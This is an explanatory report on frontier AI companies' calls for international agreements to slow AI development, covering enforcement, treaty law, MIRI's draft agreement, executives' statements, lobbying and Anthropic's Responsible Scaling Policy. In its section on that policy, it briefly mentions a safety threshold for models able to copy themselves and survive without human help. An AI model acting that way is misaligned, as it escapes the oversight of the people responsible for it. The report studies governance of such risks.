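# AI companies' calls for international AI agreements, and whether companies can enforce them

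## What enforcing an AI agreement requires, and what a company lacks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies are some months behind. Since 2023, leaders of the American companies have asked governments for international rules on their own technology, and in 2026 several asked for a slowdown that outsiders could verify. This section examines how much of such an agreement a private company could supply and how much could come only from a government.

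The companies say they are calling for an international agreement, rather than stopping on their own, because of competition. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic had made the argument as a company in June. In a statement reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it conceded that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange, but said it would mostly give the lead to developers that continued. OpenAI focuses more on who has the right to decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a company report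 saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) roughly estimates that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A single American company has much closer rivals, so its pause would presumably gain less time.

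The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the July petition complained, among other things, that the industry was asking Washington to halt work it could in theory halt itself. That seems half right, because each company can stop only its own work. But it is also convenient for a company that would rather continue to believe that it can't stop first.

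### Four jobs, and who can do them

Enforcing an agreement means making sure that a party that breaches it loses more than it gains. This requires somebody to make the rules, detect possible breaches, judge whether a breach took place, and impose a penalty.

A state can make rules for everyone on its territory, including firms that lobbied against them, and can work with other states to extend those rules abroad, whereas a company can set rules for itself and propose them to others. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe such a scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. The weakness of a voluntary version is that a developer that never joins has no obligation to pause.

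Companies have most to offer on detection. A developer knows what a large training run looks like from the inside, and it can open its own logs, data centres and staff to inspectors. It can also help build the measuring tools, which are still immature for a pause. But it can't enter a competitor's building to inspect it. A state has search warrants, customs records, satellites and intelligence agencies, and it can protect an employee who reports a breach.

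Deciding whether someone has broken an agreement requires a judge whose ruling the accused has to accept. States have courts, and treaties often set up a council or technical body to do this. Companies could agree by contract to use an arbitrator, which would work among those that signed. Without one, the judgment would come from a competitor that profits from a guilty verdict, and the accused can't be expected to accept it.

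Of the powers needed to enforce an agreement, companies most lack the power to punish violations. A government can fine a company, close it, seize its equipment or imprison its managers, and against a foreign government it can use sanctions, export controls and, as a last resort, force. A company can refuse to do business with the violator, publicise the breach, sue if there is a contract, or resume racing. Resuming the race is probably a developer's strongest threat, but carrying it out would end the slowdown it was meant to protect.

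### Why a company cannot be party to a treaty

International law settles part of this division of labour. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules for treaties, "applies to treaties between States", according to the text archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law. A second convention, published by the NUS Centre for International Law as *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), covers treaties involving international organizations, such as the UN. Neither convention provides for companies as parties. This is largely true regardless of which governments have ratified. The International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that the 1969 text codifies existing customary law and so arguably binds every state.

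A government can of course sign a contract with a company, but the contract is not a treaty and gives the company no vote on one. That leaves a developer four ways to take part:

- It can lobby. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials.
- It can advise on the content of rules. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has floated an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported.
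- It can sign a voluntary text, which binds it about as far as its reputation does.
- It can come under regulation, when a state that has joined a treaty passes a law to carry it out.

Regulation is the only one of the four that produces enforceable duties, and governments have long used it to implement treaties. Scher and colleagues cite two American cases. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after ratification of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. In both cases, companies had obligations to the US government, which in turn had obligations to other governments.

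### How large a penalty has to be

A simple condition shows why the power to impose costs matters so much. Let G be what a developer gains by breaking an agreement, p the probability that somebody detects the breach, and F the penalty that follows. The penalty deters when

p × F > G.

As an invented example, suppose that secretly training a more capable model would earn a developer $5 billion, and that inspectors have a 40% chance of noticing. F then has to exceed $12.5 billion ($5 billion ÷ 0.4). If the chance of detection falls to 20%, F has to exceed $25 billion. The same is true if detection stays at 40% but the body that judges the case convicts only half the time, because an offender also takes the chance of acquittal into account.

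Now suppose that only a rival company can respond. It exposes the breach, ends every joint project and wins over some customers, costing the offender $1 billion (also an invented figure, and perhaps too high). At a 40% chance of detection, the expected cost is $0.4 billion, against a gain of $5 billion. Even if detection were certain, the offender would lose $1 billion and keep the $5 billion gain. Companies could therefore monitor each other very well and still profit from breaking the agreement.

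A state can also deter violations by taking away the gain. If a detected offender forfeits the whole $5 billion and also pays the penalty, the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G, and the penalty needed drops from $12.5 billion to $7.5 billion. Taking away the gain matters a good deal for AI because a developer might believe it is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors, and could then expect a gain so large that no fine would deter it. Enforcers would have to stop such a developer's training before it finished.

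The same logic explains why developers might race even though they would all prefer a joint pause. Each cell in the table below lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second. The values are again invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A races in either case, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the labs' situation. An expected penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make pausing the better choice for both.

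These may not be the right payoffs, though. Scher and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence is lose-lose and that the incentive to cheat is an illusion. Suppose they are right, and racing against a rival that has paused is worth only 2 because it might end in disaster. Each developer's best reply to a pause is then to pause, and each races only if it expects the other to. In that case the two mostly need confidence in each other, which verification could supply without much punishment. Anthropic seems to think it is in this second game. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause provided that its closest competitors did the same "in a verifiable manner", an offer that makes little sense for a company with the payoffs in the table. But developers may disagree about the odds of disaster, and one that thinks the table is correct will race against rivals that have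 paused unless it faces a real penalty.

### A draft with all four jobs in it

Advocates of a halt have written treaties that try to supply real penalties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a much fuller agreement. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Their agreement spells out what enforcement would involve, though no government has adopted it and they call its numbers guesses.

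The agreement would bar every member state from developing artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead as the initial members of an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and update the definitions.

The limits on training use a count of the arithmetic operations that go into a model, in units called FLOP:

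- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer's government must report the run in advance and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may carry out post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train at all, apart from exceptions that the Technical Body can grant for things like medical technology.

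These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already over the limit by then. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather have based the limits on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they used computation instead.

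Inspectors can't observe FLOP directly, so they would mostly monitor chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The cut-off is set there because 16 H100s need roughly a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned level, whereas 100,000 would reach the banned level in under three hours. The Technical Body would track new chips from the factory onwards, which looks feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch them. Inside the declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matches. If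 they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Suspected secret sites are subject to challenge inspections. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. When one state raises a concern about another, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Council can then order more monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

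The Council's consensus rule leaves a gap in enforcement, because its first two members are the United States and China. Read literally, the rule means neither could face a challenge inspection, or a finding that it had cheated, without its own vote. To compensate, the draft relies on action outside the Council. Both countries keep running their own intelligence operations against each other, and any member state with credible evidence may take what the draft calls Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval. Except in emergencies, it must try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans before turning to sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strikes on the facilities involved. The Council reviews each action, and the other members promise not to retaliate against one that met the conditions. These provisions also apply to countries outside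 the agreement. To leave, a country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. In the deterrence condition, these measures work largely by reducing G, because an offender whose data centre has been shut down gains nothing from the breach.

Companies would not sign this agreement, but many of its requirements would affect them. Each state would promise not to permit prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction, and would have to give a domestic agency the power to punish offenders. A frontier developer would have to end its largest training runs and show foreign inspectors the code and data of smaller ones. It would keep ownership of its chips but need approval to move them. It would have to drop research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it might have to host American and Chinese auditors. It could not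 enforce a non-disclosure agreement against an employee who reported a violation. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI writes that researchers who move there to continue banned work should know that they risk arrest.

### Why the authors want it, and whether states would

Scher and colleagues start from expert estimates of around a 10% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, and argue that governments don't accept risks nearly that high in other fields, such as nuclear power. They doubt that developers will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, before somebody builds a superintelligence. They think a halt has to cover every country because any lead in AI development is short.

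They seem least happy about the research ban. They justify it by arguing that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 41 in five years, and they expect clusters of under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Limits on chips alone would therefore gradually stop working.

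Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states lack the political will to accept these terms. The United States would give up its technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and hurt an industry to which roughly 40% of the stock market is now linked, according to Axios. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would hold the country back against China, and Fortune (2026) describes the idea that a pause would favour China as a long-held belief. China would have to admit American inspectors to its data centres and sign a text that openly raises the possibility of air strikes. Scher and colleagues also expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

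Companies could add to the resistance. MIRI expects that firms outside the agreement will undercut those inside it, and that the firms losing business will lobby their governments against joining. It proposes banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out and offering members access to shared computing. These measures would do nothing to get the United States and China to join, but they could work if both did, since hardly anyone else could then get advanced chips in quantity.

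The nuclear precedent also offers limited reassurance. The draft borrows heavily from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI hopes for at least that level of adherence. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it, despite sanctions. MIRI's agreement would have to work much better than the treaty, because the world has survived four exceptions but, by MIRI's account, could not survive one superintelligence.

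The draft's supporters argue that political will can arrive suddenly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions a near miss or a surge of public support as possible triggers, and Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, points to former enemies that formed military coalitions against an urgent common threat. In the meantime, they propose a gradual approach. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and tracking chips domestically, then notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. This is more believable than adopting the full agreement at once, and it is how arms control has usually proceeded.

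The trouble with a gradual route is that the draft agreement will go out of date. It controls the training of new models but lets people run old ones, because the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do much to advance AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can substantially automate that research, an agreement would also have to police their everyday use, which is harder and more intrusive. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Writing code is only part of research, but it is a large enough part that a treaty signed now would probably need to cover everyday use too.

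## What company leaders asked for between 2023 and January 2026

Years before MIRI drafted its agreement, AI company leaders had proposed several of its measures, including inspectors and a limit on the speed of progress. They were much vaguer about what their own companies would do in the meantime, and their clearest promise, which was also the earliest, did not involve any government.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

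In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter on how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

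The offer would require OpenAI to stop competing just when winning looked most valuable, and the rival wouldn't have to promise anything in return. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to winning, and a project that thought it qualified would have no way to make OpenAI keep its promise.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from early 2023, still cited the clause as one of the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, does not include the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be slightly too strong, since the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. Altman now predicts that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious problems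 "before proceeding further with our work", but he does not say what would trigger this.

In January 2026 Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. By that estimate, OpenAI's old trigger may already have been close. Anyone who believed the estimate and considered Anthropic a safety-conscious project could have argued that OpenAI should at least be discussing terms, but OpenAI kept competing.

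### The six-month pause letter

The best-known early call for a pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Its main request was that every AI lab stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly.

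Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted governments to set up dedicated AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. They quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of computation used for new models, and said that point had come.

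Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Hassabis later told his biographer that a six-month moratorium wouldn't help, because only the signatories would stop, China would carry on, and nobody would be monitoring it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it "sort of a collective action problem" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. These objections seem fair, because the signatories had asked for verification without explaining who would do it or how.

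Hassabis also argued that a pause could make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year pause, so by its end a lone programmer might own enough computing power to train a frontier model. Instead of a few leading developers who know each other, there would be many who don't. This is a serious problem for a long pause that doesn't restrict hardware, which is partly why MIRI's draft controls chips as well as training. The argument is much weaker against a six-month pause, because hardware would barely change in that time.

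Elon Musk did sign the letter, but his case shows how little a signature can reveal. A state filing dates the founding of his company X.AI to 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter came out, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*. By April he had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. He later told a conference in France that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause but had wanted to put his view on the record. In July he publicly launched the company as xAI, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). According to NBC San Diego, he said at the launch that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

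LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a call for a pause while trying to accelerate his own effort. Hoffman wasn't neutral, since he had co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI, and had sat on OpenAI's board, but his suspicion was reasonable. The pause would have stopped only the training of models stronger than GPT-4, and Musk's company, xAI, was months away from having any model. A pause would have hindered Musk very little while keeping OpenAI from training a stronger model.

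It's also possible that Musk was sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who wants a joint pause may still race without one. Outsiders can't tell this apart from signing in bad faith, so his signature is weak evidence of either.

### OpenAI's inspectorate and speed limit

Two months after the letter, OpenAI made the most detailed proposal that any frontier developer put forward in this period. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields. They made two main requests:

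- Coordination between the leading projects. Major governments could set up a single project for existing developers to join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation backing the agreement.
- An international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed them.

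The yearly limit is an early proposal for pacing, which means slowing progress without stopping it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever didn't suggest a rate or the measure of capability that such a limit would need. Inspectors would probably have to limit computation instead, as in MIRI's draft. OpenAI did say that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way".

A limit on computation would have to get stricter over time, though. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of how fast algorithms improve, the same amount of computation is worth about three times as much a year later. If C is the largest training run that the authority allows in the first year, and it wants the effective size of the largest run to grow by a factor g each year, then the limit after t years is

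C × (g ÷ 3)ᵗ.

Even a fairly generous authority that let the effective size double every year (g = 2) would have to cut the permitted computation by a third annually. After three years, the largest legal run would use only about 30% of the original computation. The factor of three is uncertain, but for any g below it, developers would have to accept smaller training runs each year while chips got cheaper. They seem unlikely to do that voluntarily, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever didn't say what would happen to a developer that refused.

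They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. They said the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, so a halt would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. This position directly opposed calls for governments to prohibit frontier development.

The proposal contained very little about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI suggested that, as a first step, companies "could voluntarily agree" to begin on some of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then make it law. It did not announce that it was starting to do this itself. It also wanted to exempt models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits, and considered the risks of existing AI comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposed rules would therefore not have applied to anything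 OpenAI was selling at the time.

### The extinction statement and a CERN for AI

At the end of May 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 prominent people signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

The sentence contained no policy and no promise, which is presumably why so many competitors could agree on it. Hassabis had wanted to add something about the benefits of AI, and has said that he signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. That seems reasonable, because a government deciding whether to give up sovereignty over a technology needs some reason to think it is dangerous, and a warning from the people building it is harder to dismiss than one from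 their critics. But the companies whose leaders signed kept training larger models.

Hassabis preferred to have scientists finish developing AGI together. He has long talked about an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes his description of the idea from January 2026. The world's best researchers would collaborate on the "final steps" to AGI, and philosophers, economists and social scientists would help work out what people wanted from it.

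Hassabis has also proposed a body modelled on the IAEA, which would check that competing developers follow the rules, whereas a joint laboratory would try to end the race by merging them. The laboratory would probably need an inspectorate as well, since a company or country could otherwise stay out and train its own AGI. The laboratory would also need the leading companies to hand over researchers, computing power and perhaps their best models. Hassabis did not offer any of these on behalf of Google, which owns DeepMind, when he described the idea in January. By July he was asking for a US-led watchdog whose rules would cover frontier models from any country, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

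### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis and Amodei spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026 (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). Amodei expected AI to overtake humans within a couple of years, while Hassabis still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" than even he predicted might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own.

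The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, then told Amodei, "Well, you could just slow down." He answered that the United States had adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slowed. He proposed instead to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said that would leave a competition "between me and Demis", which he was very confident they could work out.

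This division of labour roughly fits what companies can and can't do. The state would hold back the foreign rival with export controls, and the companies would handle the rest among themselves. But Amodei's version left out OpenAI, xAI and Meta, and he didn't explain what he and Hassabis would agree to, or what either could do if the other cheated. It also relied on the US government to restrict chip exports, while, as Minton Beddoes pointed out, the Trump administration wanted to sell chips to China to tie it to American suppliers.

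At another Davos event, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

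Safety advocates applauded Hassabis online. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, also came away trusting him more than Altman or Amodei, but thought his statement was "a pretty easy thing to say" when nobody expected the other players to agree. Hassabis had said he would probably advocate a pause, which is weaker than a conditional commitment, where a company promises to stop if the others do. He also runs a subsidiary, and Google's management might have disagreed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out when the company would hold back its own models, but Amodei offered no new restraint on stage.

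Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* that the executives' message was "one of helplessness". They wanted somebody to step in. At the same meeting, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, described the multilateral institutions that countries like his rely on as under threat. Hashim largely took the executives at their word, but their record on laws that governments tried to pass gives some reason for caution.

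### What the companies did about binding rules

The European Union's AI Act is a broad law that puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the draft. The company argued in 2022 that officials should not treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk, a label that would have brought requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included several of the amendments OpenAI had proposed.

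PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments in September 2022 and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI sent those comments before it released ChatGPT and eight months before it asked for an international inspectorate, so it wasn't privately opposing rules at the same time as it publicly requested them. Still, it had got much of what it wanted by the time Altman was calling for stronger regulation.

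California's SB 1047 was a closer test because it applied to the most expensive models. The bill called for extra safety checks on models that cost more than $100 million to train, and for a way to shut them down, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. OpenAI mainly objected that the bill put state officials in charge of national security matters, such as the use of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, which the company thought the federal government should handle. It also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of California.

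Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers, said they were disappointed but not surprised.

Among the other developers, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it even though xAI would have had to comply, which counts somewhat in his favour after the pause letter episode. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

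Political spending is harder to interpret. According to Transformer, big technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025, including $26.29 million by Meta, $13.1 million by Google and $3 million by OpenAI. Those totals cover lobbying on all issues, and they don't show whether the companies supported or opposed any particular AI bill. The $10 million that Musk reportedly gave to a pro-Trump Senate candidate doesn't show his position on AI bills either.

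Election spending is more revealing. In August 2025 Brockman, who had co-written OpenAI's proposal for an international inspectorate, joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in backing Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who prefer a single, light national framework to stricter state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

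### Is a global agreement a safe thing to ask for?

Critics can argue from this record that a company gives up nothing by asking for a worldwide agreement as long as no government is about to deliver one. In this view, the request makes the company look responsible and gives it an argument against any rule that is closer to passing. The company can tell California lawmakers that the federal government should act, and tell federal lawmakers that nothing will work without China, while it continues to train its models.

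A company can object to one bill and still want a treaty. A law can be badly drafted or give the job to the wrong agency. It can also bind a company without binding its rivals, and a developer that would gladly join a common pause does worst if it pauses alone. OpenAI made a version of this argument to Wiener. *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*, published by OODA Loop, quotes the company as saying that federal rules would position the United States "to lead the development of global standards".

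The reply holds up fairly well in the EU's case. OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted strict rules only above a high capability threshold, and GPT-3 was far below it. This position is consistent but also very convenient, because OpenAI never specified the threshold and could say that each new model fell below it.

The argument that a company can't hold back alone works less well for California's SB 1047, which was aimed at the largest models and would have covered OpenAI's main American competitors too. There was no comparable federal law. The bill wouldn't have applied to China, but neither would a federal law, which OpenAI said it wanted.

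A treaty reaches companies through domestic law, so a company that sincerely wants a treaty should also care about domestic law. It doesn't have to support every bill, but it should be able to name the changes that would win its support. Anthropic did this in California, which makes the charge of insincerity less convincing against Anthropic than against OpenAI. OpenAI's 2023 plan began with a step that needed no legislation, in which companies would voluntarily start doing what an inspectorate might later require. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote the plan, set no date for this step.

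## Promises to stop: the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This was a voluntary step of roughly the kind OpenAI had suggested. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds for the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company couldn't bring a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

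Sixteen companies signed at the summit, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, two of them Chinese (01.AI and MiniMax). DeepSeek did not sign, but Chinese and American developers had still accepted the same written promise to stop, which their governments have never done.

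The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a year later, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. They did not check which of them had signed the Seoul commitments. If their count is complete, at most 12 of the 20 signatories had produced a framework, which was the easiest part of the promise.

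The promise to stop is weak because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The Seoul text doesn't assign anyone to rule on a breach, and it sets no penalty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best case for judging how far such promises can be relied on, because it was the first framework of this kind and included an explicit pledge to pause, which Anthropic later withdrew.

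### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of the policy eight months before the Seoul summit. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required security measures against theft of the model and safeguards on its use. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced these protections.

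Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It would set the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which danger was expected. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore reach at most about two-thirds of that level by the next test, which left time to stop. If the safeguards weren't ready when a warning came, training would pause until they were. If a model had already overshot, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

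This arithmetic depended on measurements that nobody could make reliably. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure after admitting in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

But the pledge was quite strong. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic described the pledge as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A unilateral commitment is one that a company keeps whatever its competitors do.

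### The exceptions for reckless competitors

Under a narrow exception in Version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as it could. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards did not qualify. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said in a footnote that it could not relax a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

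The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opened by restating the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, it also broadened the exception. Under the wording in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

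This is very close to the excuse that Anthropic had rejected in 2023. A rogue state about to cause a catastrophe would be rare, whereas a competitor with weaker safeguards is fairly normal in the industry. So the pledge had become conditional by October 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic withdrew it. Readers could not have learned this from the opening summary alone. In the main text of version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model caught up with one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was in place.

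### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer implied that the company would pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The main justification was a collective action problem. If one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would decide how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

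In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished. US policy had also moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the protections that higher levels might require could be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

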